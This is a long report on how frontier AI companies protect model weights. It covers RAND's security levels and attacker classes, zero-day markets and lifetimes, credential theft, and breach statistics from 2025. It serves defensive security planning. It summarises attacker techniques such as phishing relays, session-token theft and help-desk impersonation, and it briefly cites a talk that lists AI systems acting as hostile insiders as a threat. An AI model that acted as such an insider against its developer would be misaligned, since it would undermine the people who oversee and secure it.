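Some of RAND's suggested figures conflict. For researchers who need to run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests a secure environment that caps the total data leaving it, for example at less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. It also suggests a possible quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quota, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. A security team should treat such figures as starting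 points and calculate its own limits.

RAND also specifies two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, to account for how measures interact and for the chance that some fail. Security professionals call this use of several lines of defence "defence in depth". A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even if all the others had failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and a failure of any one counts as a failure of the whole system's security.

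The number of layers needed depends mainly on how many zero-days an attacker is likely to have. An OC3 attacker may have one occasionally, an OC4 attacker probably has many, and an OC5 attacker can keep producing them. If an attacker has a 50% chance of defeating any one layer and the layers are independent, the chance of defeating all of them is 25% with two layers, about 6% with four and about 0.4% with eight.

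It is hard to make layers fully independent. Two layers that run on the same operating system may share a flaw, and an administrator who manages both could open both. RAND gives no calculation to justify eight layers instead of six or ten.

The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, and differed over details at SL3. Their disagreements about SL4 and SL5 were more basic. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also found it easier to agree on which measures belonged in a benchmark than on which ones mattered most, so a company that can't afford every measure at once has little guidance on what to do first.

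### Five vectors across the levels

The table follows five vectors through RAND's benchmarks. It leaves out SL1, which has no measure aimed specifically at any of the five.

| Vector | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra copies of the weights | Weights only on servers; the company blocks unauthorized copies or searches for them regularly | A few central locations; at most 20 people can make copies, and each full copy needs approval from several people | Copies only in protected setups, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Copies only on a completely isolated network or in specialized tamperproof hardware |
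| Insider bribery | None | Background checks; repeated screening of staff with sensitive access; interfaces that let staff use the weights without reading them | Closer monitoring, on the model of the US programme for nuclear weapons staff; occasional integrity tests | Nobody works on the system alone; staff who handle sensitive material get protection and counterintelligence support |
| Side channels | None | No dedicated measure, but the weights no longer share machines with other organizations | Protection against the simplest attacks, such as keeping the machines away from untrusted devices and thin shared walls | Added noise and time delays; computing time no longer depends on the values of the weights |
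| Pressure through investors | None | None | Thorough vetting of investors and others with influence | No further measure aimed at investors |
| Zero-days at scale | None | Two independent layers | Four layers; devices with far fewer features to attack; a security team that can find zero-days itself | Eight layers; a dedicated team searching for flaws; software only from the most trusted sources |

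Defences against extra copies start earliest, which makes sense because taking an unguarded file needs little skill. At SL2, the company mainly looks for unauthorised copies. By SL4, it relies on hardware that limits how fast the weights can be moved, even if an attacker takes over the software.

Measures against bribery start at SL3, as the rule implies. RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2, because the SL2 benchmark isn't designed to stop them. At SL3, the interfaces employees use matter as much as background checks, because an attacker gains much less by bribing someone who can run the model but cannot read the weights.

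The rule shows where a defence should begin, but not how much stronger it should become as the attacker improves. For example, organizational leverage, the vector that includes pressure through investors, scores 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, but the SL5 benchmark does not make investor vetting any stricter. A company at SL5 depends instead on general restrictions, such as requiring several people to approve any removal of data from the isolated network.

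### The eight vectors for states

RAND counts eight vectors that score 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. They include:

- candidate placement
- organizational leverage
- model extraction
- military takeover

The report's text gives the total but doesn't list the eight. Its descriptions of four other vectors suggest that they are also mostly beyond criminals. RAND expects only a few capable states to be able to break the basic encryption schemes that access control depends on. It thinks placing deliberate backdoors in widely used infrastructure is extremely difficult for anyone except a few states and some large technology companies. Probably only very well-resourced attackers can steal the secret material behind a widely used protocol, and defeating the physical protection inside a device probably takes a large organization with experience of physical attacks. These descriptions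 are weaker evidence than scores, because a vector that is difficult for criminals can still score 2 for OC3.

A company that plans only against criminals can leave out vectors that involve getting a trained agent hired, because a criminal syndicate can more easily look for an employee to bribe. A state may prefer an agent whom the company trusts and who will stay for years.

This reasoning is safe only if the company is right about who wants its model. RAND presents the eight vectors as a warning because many companies may never have considered them. A company that spent years defending against criminals could have no plan for these vectors when a foreign intelligence service becomes interested in its models.

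In practice, a company at SL3 has some protection against at least two of the eight vectors. It does background checks on all employees, which makes placing an agent harder. It also blocks queries that look like attempts to copy the model or work out its parameters. RAND includes these measures in SL3 even though candidate placement and model extraction both score 1 for OC3, probably because the measures also help against other vectors.

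### How well the rule holds up

The scores assume a victim with only SL1 protections, so they show where a company first needs a defence, but not whether an attack would still work once that defence is in place. For example, bribery scores 4 for OC3 against a company with no programme for detecting hostile insiders, but nobody has published a score for bribery against a company with background checks, restricted interfaces and close monitoring.

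The scores therefore don't show whether a company that meets a security level can stop the attackers that level is meant to stop. RAND defines SL3 as a system that can likely stop OC3 attackers, but the only evidence that its SL3 benchmark meets this definition is the experts' judgment of the benchmark as a whole. A second table of scores, for a company that already meets SL3, would help, as would results from red-teaming, in which a company pays skilled testers to attack it. At SL3, RAND wants those testers to have the source code and employee credentials. Such tests could show which defences fail, although a test of a few weeks or months can't reproduce a state operation that runs for years.

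The rule also becomes circular at SL1, where a score above 1 for OC1 shows what an amateur can still do despite the SL1 measures. Social engineering scores 3 for OC1, so applying the rule strictly would mean SL1 needs a stronger defence. RAND instead waits until SL2 to require security keys, small devices that resist fake login pages much better than codes sent by text message. SL1 can still stop most amateurs, because an amateur who tricks one employee must do much more to steal terabytes of weights, but the scores alone aren't enough to show that.

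Sometimes a measure appears at a higher security level than the rule implies. Organizationally approved access, which depends on the company's own leaders, scores 2 for OC3. The most direct measure against it appears only at SL4, where staff get clear instructions for reporting suspicious access, including to the FBI if a senior official is involved. The SL3 benchmark requires several people to approve any full copy of the weights, but that does little if all of them are complicit.

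A small change in a score can move a defence by a whole level. Zero-days at scale score 1 for OC2 and 2 for OC3, so measures against them begin at SL3. The experts disagreed widely about this vector, and if the OC3 score had been 1, the rule would have moved the first measure to SL4 and the list of state-only vectors would have had nine entries. Each score is a rounded summary of expert opinion, so a company just below a threshold shouldn't put much weight on which side it is on.

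SL3 has a different problem because OC3 covers both criminal syndicates and insiders, who call for partly different defences, and RAND includes both sets in the benchmark. A company therefore has to limit what its own researchers can do with the weights and install critical updates within days, even if it worries mainly about outside hackers or mainly about its staff. A good argument for combining the two sets is that a hacker who steals an employee's account has much the same access as a dishonest employee, so many insider measures work against both.

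Because SL3 combines requirements for defending against outsiders and insiders, a rating below SL3 doesn't show which defences a company lacks. A company with excellent defences against outsiders but almost no insider programme would fall below SL3, as would a company with the reverse. The same attacker might find it easy to steal from one and very hard to steal from the other.

### A standard for the top level

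The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) starts from the attacker at the top of RAND's scale. Its 43 controls are based on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and are meant to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft.

Because the attacker is fixed, scores aren't needed to sort measures into levels. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues instead chose controls for their first revision by how long they would take to put in place. They concentrated on facilities that a company has to build, hardware it has to order and organizational skills it has to develop years in advance. They want to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and they argue that companies can't add these things quickly once the need becomes urgent.

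This makes the standard different from the SL5 benchmark. A measure that a company could adopt in a week might matter just as much for stopping a state, but it is less urgent to write down now. Meeting the 43 controls would therefore prepare a company for SL5 without necessarily getting it there. RAND similarly advises companies to start early on slow measures if they need to climb several levels within a few years, though it generally recommends completing one level before spending heavily on the next.

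*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a group of about 50 people from AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers and the national security world who set out to write a technical standard for SL5. The group aims to let American AI companies switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. It divided its technical work into machine, network, software, supply chain and personnel security. These areas correspond to many of the routes in RAND's list, but they are organised by the kind of system that engineers must protect.

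*Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by one of the group's leaders, gives some idea of the threats the group had in mind a year earlier: theft of weights and algorithmic secrets, sabotage, and AI systems that might themselves act as hostile insiders. RAND's rule can't produce requirements for all of these, because its scores measure only how much an attack helps someone steal the weights. An attack that secretly damages a model could be easy for a state to carry out and still have no score.

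The same talk suggests that two groups aiming at SL5 might choose different measures. RAND's benchmark requires protection equivalent to what the US government gives its most tightly restricted secrets. Thiergart argued that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry, which employs many foreign nationals, and that strict limits on sharing information between teams would reduce productivity too much. She wanted to adapt government methods where possible and invent new ones where necessary. Until someone builds and tests the adapted methods, it is hard to know whether they would stop an OC5 attacker.

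### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. *Daily Sabah* attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and notes that Reuters could not verify it. The public accounts don't list the measures each company has or lacks, so the rating is much less informative than an audit would be.

One named expert, former White House National Security Council official Brianna Rosen, supported it. She has studied both companies' security and told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. It added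 that no leading AI developer had reached the necessary level. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports OpenAI's reply that it protects its models with several layers of security, some using AI.

The rating is plausible given earlier estimates. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If both estimates are roughly right, the leading companies rose by less than one level in a year and a half. But the two assessments are informal and come from different people, so they can't measure progress that precisely.

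If a company has reached SL3 and gone no further, several routes remain open to a state:

- **Side channels:** it has no dedicated protection against an attacker who picks up secrets from a machine's emissions.
- **Investors:** it may not have checked whether a foreign government could gain influence through its funding.
- **Zero-days at scale:** it has two independent layers, where RAND recommends four against an OC4 attacker.
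- **Candidate placement:** its background checks may catch a careless applicant, but probably not an agent whom a state has prepared for years.

Insiders may be the more immediate concern for a company just below SL3. SL3 includes defence against bribed or disgruntled employees, so a company that falls short may still be exposed to people with far fewer resources than a state. Anthropic's acknowledgement about sophisticated insiders gives some support to this concern, but doesn't show whether ordinary employees could also get at the weights.

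OpenAI and Anthropic have presumably made many of the 18 vectors that score 4 or 5 for OC4 harder to use than the scores suggest, but nobody has published how much harder.

Rosen's suggested improvements are close to the SL4 benchmark. She told the newspaper that the companies would need to isolate systems from outside networks, strengthen control over suppliers and restrict employees' access to sensitive information. She also said these changes could slow the development of new models, which helps explain why competing companies have been slow to make them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and that the government should require them to.

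## How do unknown software flaws and their market affect the risk?

A company at SL3 has two independent layers of defence. Whether two are enough depends largely on how many flaws an attacker knows about in the software the company uses. RAND covers such flaws in its first category, "running unauthorized code". The four vectors in this category are ordered roughly from the easiest to obtain and least valuable to the hardest and most valuable.

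### From old flaws to secret ones

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched flaws on machines not yet updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reported but not fully patched flaws | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Single zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

A vendor fixes a flaw by publishing an update called a patch. Attackers can then target machines whose owners haven't installed it, often with ready-made tools, so even an amateur scores 3. In the breach of LastPass, a password manager, the attackers started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a patch had been available for more than two years.

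Some flaws become public before a complete patch exists. Spectre and Meltdown, for example, come from the way modern processors work, and researchers have repeatedly found similar flaws since. Vendors also keep supporting old, insecure protocol versions so that customers with old devices can still connect, and an attacker can force a connection to use one. Installing updates promptly doesn't solve this, so a company has to turn off the weak feature or keep it away from the weights.

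A zero-day has no patch, and an attack that uses one is harder for the company to detect. The best the company can do is limit how far an attacker gets after breaking in. Using zero-days at scale involves the same techniques with many more flaws. RAND compares an attacker with 2 zero-days to one with 50.

The scores don't always fall from one vector to the next. A criminal syndicate scores 3 for reported but unpatched flaws and 4 for single zero-days, although zero-days are supposed to be harder to get. RAND doesn't explain this, but one likely reason is that a syndicate can look for or buy a zero-day in whatever software its target uses, while it can exploit a publicly known flaw only if the target has it.

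### Flaws in one target and flaws in everyone's software

RAND also distinguishes two ways of choosing a flaw. In one, the attacker starts with the target, works out what software it runs and looks for a flaw there. Professional testers hired to attack companies' systems regularly find such flaws. An AI company's own software for storing and running models is an obvious place to look, because few outsiders have examined it.

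The attacker may instead start with software that almost everyone uses, such as an operating system or a browser. Flaws in such software are harder to find and far more valuable, because they work against many targets. OpenSSL, a widely used program for securing internet connections, had 21 reported high-severity flaws in nine years. Since attackers often find flaws years before anyone reports them, RAND expects capable attackers to know of several unreported flaws at any time.

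A state can therefore have the means to attack an AI company before it takes any interest in AI. Its main reason not to use a flaw is that a defender might notice the attack and report the flaw to the vendor. A state will probably save its best flaws for valuable targets, but the weights of a leading model may well be such a target.

### What a flaw costs

An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a system do what the attacker wants. RAND put the market price of a single zero-day at between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the platform. These prices roughly fit the attacker classes:

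- An OC1 attacker, with $1,000, can't afford any.
- An OC2 attacker could buy one of the cheapest with the entire budget.
- An OC3 attacker, with $1 million, could buy several mid-priced ones.
- An OC4 attacker, with $10 million, could buy four at the top price.

The scores for single zero-days rise in the same way, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 5.

Earlier prices fall within RAND's range. Errata Security's *Some notes on the RAND 0day report* (2017), a practitioner's blog post, put a full set of exploits to take over an iPhone at about $1 million and others closer to $100,000. But brokers' published lists may understate what buyers pay. *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (blkstone, 2017), also a blog post, quotes a research firm whose prices were three to five times those listed by Zerodium, a well-known broker. Prices from 2017 and 2024 are also a weak guide to the market in 2026, especially if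 AI has made flaws cheaper to find.

Labour accounts for only a small part of the price of a zero-day exploit. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study of real exploits, Ablon and Bogart (2017) found that developers took a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit, not counting the time needed to find the flaw. Most of the price came from the exploit's value to buyers and the short supply. Ablon and Bogart concluded that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

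For an attacker that already holds an exploit, the purchase price matters much less than the risk of losing the exploit. If a replacement cost $2.5 million and each use had a 2% chance of exposing the flaw, the expected loss per use would be 0.02 × $2.5 million, or $50,000, which is only 0.5% of an OC4 operation's budget.

### How long a flaw stays secret

Ablon and Bogart studied private data that outsiders rarely see, supplied by a source they call BUSBY. It covers more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. More than half of the flaws were still secret when the data ended in March 2016, so their full lifetimes were unknown. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, a statistical method that can estimate average lifetimes even when some have not yet ended.

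The exploits had an estimated mean life of 6.9 years after discovery, with a plausible range of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The Intercept (2017) reported that severe flaws were no more likely to be fixed quickly than minor ones, though the sample may have been too small to reveal a pattern.

Ablon and Bogart also measured how often someone else found and disclosed the same flaw. The median rate was about 5.7% over a year and less than 1% over 90 days. At 5.7% a year, an attacker with 50 zero-days would lose about three in a year, while an attacker with two would have an 89% chance of keeping both.

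Both figures favour hoarding, since a long life lets a state use an exploit in many operations and a low rediscovery rate gives it little reason to hurry. The low rate also weakens a public-interest argument for telling the vendor. If flaws are plentiful, fixing one leaves attackers with many others, and if they are scarce, an adversary probably won't find the same one. Ablon and Bogart also give the opposing argument, that any chance of an adversary finding the flaw is too much when the harm could be severe.

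The 5.7% figure counts only flaws that others disclosed, which is its main weakness. If a Russian agency and an American one secretly found the same flaw, it would still look undiscovered in the data. The study therefore can't measure how much rival states' collections overlap, which a government would most need to know before deciding to keep a flaw.

People in the trade also disputed the mean life. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, said he had seen an average closer to one year and a maximum of three. The gap may partly reflect how attackers obtain exploits. In Ablon and Bogart's data, flaws bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because more people know about a flaw once someone has sold it. A state that does its own research may therefore be able to use its exploits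 for much longer than one that relies on brokers.

### Whether AI is changing these figures

AI systems that find flaws could shrink or enlarge an attacker's stock of zero-days. Ablon and Bogart suggested that rediscovery was rare partly because private researchers and public bug hunters used different techniques. If both start using similar AI systems, they may find more of the same flaws. At a rediscovery rate of 40% a year, an attacker with 50 zero-days would have 30 left after one year. But the same tools could help the attacker find replacements.

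So far there is little direct evidence. Backlist's *Google reports first AI-developed zero-day exploit seen in the wild* (2026) covers a May statement by Google's threat researchers that they had caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit developed by AI, the first known case. Google thought it might have stopped a planned large-scale attack. The case supports the view that AI can add to attackers' supply of exploits, but it doesn't show how long flaws now stay secret. A study like Ablon and Bogart's with data from 2025 onwards would be far more informative.

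In the meantime, a company shouldn't rely on either the 6.9-year or the 5.7% figure. Faster rediscovery would help only if vendors fixed the flaws quickly and the company installed the patches.

### How states build up a supply

States can find flaws themselves, buy them or take them from someone else. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly discovered EternalBlue, an exploit for a Windows file-sharing protocol, years before the flaw became public. A 2017 leak showed that the CIA had zero-day exploits for phones, computers, routers and browsers. Contractors and spyware companies also develop tools for governments that lack the skills or prefer to buy. Chinese state hackers have acquired NSA exploits several times, including one they used for at least four years before anyone discovered it.

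States can also obtain flaws through law. According to RAND, China requires people who find zero-days to tell the state before they tell the company responsible for the product. RAND therefore expects the Chinese government to see most flaws reported from China before a patch exists, and cites reports that the government uses them in attacks. Many of these flaws will be usable only for a short time, because the vendor eventually hears about them too. But new reports keep arriving, so the state can still have many usable flaws at any time.

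US officials use an internal review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for use. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that if others rarely rediscover flaws and the flaws stay secret long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to share them. Errata Security accepted RAND's figures but objected to the word "stockpile", which it considered a biased term used by activists. When the government keeps a flaw, the company whose software contains it cannot learn about it from the government.

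### How tools move between attacker classes

Exploits can be stolen from the organizations that develop them. Peter Williams was a senior manager at Trenchant, the hacking division of the American defence contractor L3Harris. TechNadu's *US Contractor Trenchant Reportedly Linked to Global iPhone Hacking Toolkit Coruna* reports that he pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets, after prosecutors accused him of taking at least eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. VPN Central's *Coruna iPhone exploit kit tied to Russian spies* identifies the broker as Operation Zero and reports that the US Treasury announced sanctions on it in February 2026.

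Trenchant sold its tools to the US government and its closest intelligence allies. The Russian broker's customers could buy the results of Trenchant's years of research instead of doing that research themselves. Williams was an insider, so a single dishonest employee gave outsiders the work of a whole specialist team.

Coruna, a set of iPhone exploits, shows how far such tools can spread. Help Net Security's *Coruna* says that Google first saw it in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it. In July, a suspected Russian espionage group used it against Ukrainians. Chinese criminals later used it on a large scale to steal money and cryptocurrency. Google, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Google’s Threat Intelligence Group on Coruna, a Powerful iOS Exploit Kit* (2026), said it was unclear how the exploits passed between these groups, but that their spread suggested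 an active market for "second hand" zero-day exploits.

Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant developed at least part of Coruna, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*. That would fit a leak through Williams, but public accounts don't prove that Coruna was among the tools he sold.

By the time the criminals had Coruna, vendors had fixed most and possibly all of its flaws. The tool, which had originally included some zero-days, still worked on phones without recent updates. An AI company that updates its devices promptly would block many attacks that use second-hand tools like this, but not attacks by a buyer who gets the tool while its flaws are still secret. RAND's scores for criminals and lone professionals may be too low if state tools now reach them sooner than the experts assumed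 in 2024.

### Who used zero-days in 2025

Google's threat researchers publish a yearly count of zero-days that attackers used before a patch was available. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 for 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They attributed fewer than half to any particular kind of attacker. SecurityWeek's *Google*, an article on the same data, gives the total as 42:

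| Attacker | Zero-days in 2025, including likely cases |
|---|---|
| Spyware companies and their customers | 18 |
| State espionage groups | 15 |
| Criminals seeking money | 9 |

For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to spyware companies than to state espionage groups. Many of these companies' customers are governments, so the change is partly in who supplies the exploits. Still, it means a government no longer needs its own research teams to use zero-days. Groups linked to China used at least 10 zero-days, more than groups linked to any other state.

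Attackers used 43 of the 90 flaws against business technology, including 21 against security and networking products. Many of the networking devices can't run the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers, so attacks on them are harder to spot. An AI company's security equipment can therefore expose it to attack.

Charrier and colleagues also described a campaign linked to China in which hackers targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code. Attackers could study stolen code to find new zero-days and then use them against the victims' customers.

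The total of 90 includes only attacks that someone detected and disclosed. BUSBY supplied data on more than 200 exploits, over half of them still secret at the end of the study, so far more could be in use than Google sees. The stable yearly totals also don't show whether AI has increased the supply, because attackers may be getting better at hiding.

### Why zero-days at scale divided the experts

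The experts probably disagreed so widely about zero-days at scale because nobody outside a few agencies knows how many usable flaws a state has. Two experts could agree on every public case and still disagree about whether an OC4 operation would have five zero-days available or fifty, and about how many a state would risk on one company.

The number of zero-days an attacker holds can change which defences work. If each zero-day had a 5% chance of defeating any given layer of defence, independently of the others, an attacker with two would have about a 10% chance of defeating a single layer and a 1% chance of defeating two layers. An attacker with 50 would have chances of about 92% and 85%.

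RAND's score of 4 for OC4 supports planning for an attacker who knows of many flaws, as the SL4 benchmark does. In the example, though, the attacker with 50 zero-days would still have a 73% chance of getting through SL4's four layers. If the company also removed enough software and features to cut each flaw's chance of defeating a layer from 5% to 1%, the attacker's chance would fall to about 2%. This helps explain why the SL4 benchmark puts so much emphasis on reducing the software open to attack, and why RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points.

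Experts who think OC4 attackers have only a few usable flaws will see much of this as wasted effort, while those who think the attackers have hundreds may doubt that four layers are enough. The disagreement is harder to settle because fewer features and tighter interfaces slow researchers down, and the measures that reduce productivity most were among the most controversial in SL4 and SL5.

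## How do attackers get in with stolen credentials?

An attacker who can log in as an employee doesn't need a zero-day, and extra layers of defence add little if the same login opens all of them. Three of RAND's nine categories concern identity. Attackers can steal a credential, undermine the system that checks credentials, or reach the data by a route that the system doesn't cover. These categories contain 11 of the 38 vectors, which Nevo and colleagues scored as follows:

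| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Password guessing | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding illegitimate access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Encryption or authentication flaws | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Intentional backdoors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Code flaws in the access system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
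| Secret material behind a protocol | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Incorrect configuration | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Less secure alternative logins | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

### Why weak attackers can use them

Six of the eleven vectors score above 1 for an amateur: the four credential vectors, incorrect configuration and less secure copies. Under RAND's rule, defences against these six therefore begin at SL1, and they become stricter at SL2. Defences against the other five begin at SL3, except those against intentional backdoors, which begin at SL4.

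The six methods need little skill, and a company with many accounts gives an attacker many chances. RAND cites a finding that 6% of all passwords come from the 1,000 most common ones. If 50 employees chose their passwords the way the general public does, the chance that at least one used a password from that list would be 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95%. Likewise, if each of 500 employees had a 1% chance of falling for a fake email, the attacker would almost certainly fool at least one.

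Phishing uses fake messages or login pages to collect credentials. RAND found a phishing service that could defeat some second login checks for $400 a month, within an amateur's $1,000 budget.

Amateurs still score only 3 for social engineering, probably because most employees' accounts don't get an attacker close to the weights. The attacker then has to expand that initial access, which scores 2 for an amateur and 5 for a syndicate or insider. The attackers who hacked the Sands Hotel company broke into a poorly protected test server, found a senior engineer's credentials there and used them to reach the rest of the network.

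Some of the experts told RAND about "break glass" access, which lets a few people reach very sensitive information in an emergency, sometimes including all the relevant encryption keys. Some of these people work in legal departments and know little about security. RAND was particularly concerned about this kind of access because it bypasses many other defences.

### What multifactor authentication leaves open

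SL1 requires multifactor authentication, which means a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. This stops most simple password guessing, but it only protects the login itself.

A fake login page can relay the victim's password and login code to the real site as the victim types them. Security keys, which RAND requires from SL2 up, prevent this because the key's reply is valid only for the real site's address.

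Security keys protect only the login. The site then gives the user's browser a session token, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in from page to page. Anyone who copies the token can pose as the logged-in user. Criminals collect tokens and saved passwords with infostealers, malicious programs that search a computer for credentials. A company can limit the damage by making tokens expire quickly or tying them to one device.

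Attackers can also get in through the help desk, which has to be able to reset accounts when employees lose their phones or keys. An attacker who convinces support staff that they are a locked-out employee can get their own device registered as the second proof of identity. According to The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks*, attackers now target help desks and support procedures for this purpose. The British retailer Marks & Spencer suspended online orders for about six weeks in 2025 after an attack that began with impersonation. Its chairman told members of Parliament that the attackers had used a real person's details to pose as that person, and that a third party was involved in the entry.

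Many accounts are service accounts, which programs use to reach other systems. A program can't check a phone or press the button on a security key, so it usually proves its identity with a stored key or token. Anyone who steals that key or token can often use it from another machine.

### Attacks on the access system itself

Multifactor authentication gives no protection if an attacker can make the system accept a forged credential. In the SolarWinds campaign, a Russian espionage operation discovered in 2020, the attackers forged login tokens for their victims' Microsoft cloud accounts. The systems treated the tokens as proof of a completed login, so the attackers didn't need to trick anyone with a fake email at that stage.

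Few attackers can break the basic encryption schemes, but an access system also includes code that generates keys, issues tokens and checks permissions. An attacker only needs to break the weakest part, and an ordinary programming error may let a user with few permissions become an administrator.

Sometimes the weakness is deliberate. TETRA, a radio standard that police forces use around the world, had an export version whose encryption keys were effectively only 32 bits long. An ordinary computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible keys. The weakness dated from 1995, but the public learned of it only in 2023.

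An attacker can also steal a secret that many systems rely on. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates websites use to prove their identity, created false certificates. These exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users, who had no way to prevent it. In 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to break into users' accounts.

These vectors score low for weak attackers because such a flaw or secret is hard to find, though using it afterwards can take little effort. RAND estimates that an attacker who had broken an encryption or authentication scheme could easily use the method 10,000 times a year, but each use would raise the risk of discovery.

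### Routes that avoid the access system

A company can have strong login checks on its main systems and still leave data somewhere that doesn't use them. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including secret keys and users' chats. The researchers didn't need a password, so a second login check would have made no difference.

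Attackers can also get in through older login methods or pages that don't require a password. Attackers got into the software company Citrix by guessing passwords through an old email protocol that lacked the protections of newer logins. Hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left the control pages for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, open without a password.

Stealing an extra copy of the weights is the most dangerous of these routes for an AI company. Its score rises from 3 for OC3 to 5 for OC4. RAND doesn't explain the increase, but a state operation has a year and 100 people to search for a forgotten copy.

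### How breaches began in 2025

RAND's appendix relied on surveys from 2021 and 2022, in which social engineering was the most common part of an attack. It also cited Google Cloud's finding that weak passwords accounted for nearly half of security incidents on customers' accounts. The newest large studies have different results.

The 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly study of data breaches covers more than 31,000 incidents and over 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, from November 2024 to October 2025 (ThaiCERT, *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks*, 2026). Software flaws accounted for 31% of initial entries, up from 20% a year earlier (Infosecurity Magazine, *Verizon DBIR*), and abuse of stolen credentials accounted for 13% (eSecurity Planet, *2026 Verizon DBIR*). This was the first time in the study's 19 years that credentials had lost first place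 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026).

Part of the fall comes from a change in method. According to Descope, a company that sells login software, Verizon added a separate category for pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win someone's trust. Under the previous year's method, credential abuse would have been 16%. Verizon also found credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches, more than any other vector. Attackers often break in through a flaw and then use stolen credentials to get further in, which is why RAND lists expanding access separately.

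The entry figures come from 19,905 breaches and exclude those caused by employees' errors or misuse. They therefore leave out many misconfigurations and don't measure how common that vector is.

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, has a smaller but more detailed set of cases. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on over 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* points out that the shares count only cases where investigators could identify the way in. The overall shares below are from Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), and SecurityWeek reported those for cloud systems:

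| Way in | All investigations | Cloud intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Software exploits | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing (deceptive phone calls) | 11% | 23% |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |

Stolen credentials started another 16% of the cloud intrusions. Together with the two kinds of phishing, they account for 54%, nine times the share that began with exploits. The cloud figures are the better guide for an AI developer that trains and runs its models in the cloud. They don't reliably predict future attacks, though, because two criminal groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider, were behind much of the voice phishing. The figures also cover only companies that called Mandiant in.

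Both studies cover organisations of every kind, and espionage groups made up only 16% of the attacker groups that Mandiant observed in 2025, so the studies offer little evidence about how a state would try to steal a model. Google Cloud reports that espionage intrusions went undiscovered for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for all intrusions. Over 122 days, an intruder could copy a terabyte at less than 1 megabit per second, which is slower than many video calls. The size of the weights protects them much less if an intruder has that long and the company only watches for sudden large transfers.

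SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* adds that 73% of ransomware victims had an infostealer infection or a credential leak in the year before the attack. SpyCloud sells protection against such leaks. The figure is less striking than it seems because small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year and larger ones 20, so many companies that escaped ransomware must have had leaks too.

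Criminals also trade access they have already gained. The National CIO Review reports a delay of 22 seconds between one group's entry and the next group's activity. RAND assumes a lone professional or a syndicate starts without access to the target, but either could buy it.

### Midnight Blizzard's intrusion into Microsoft

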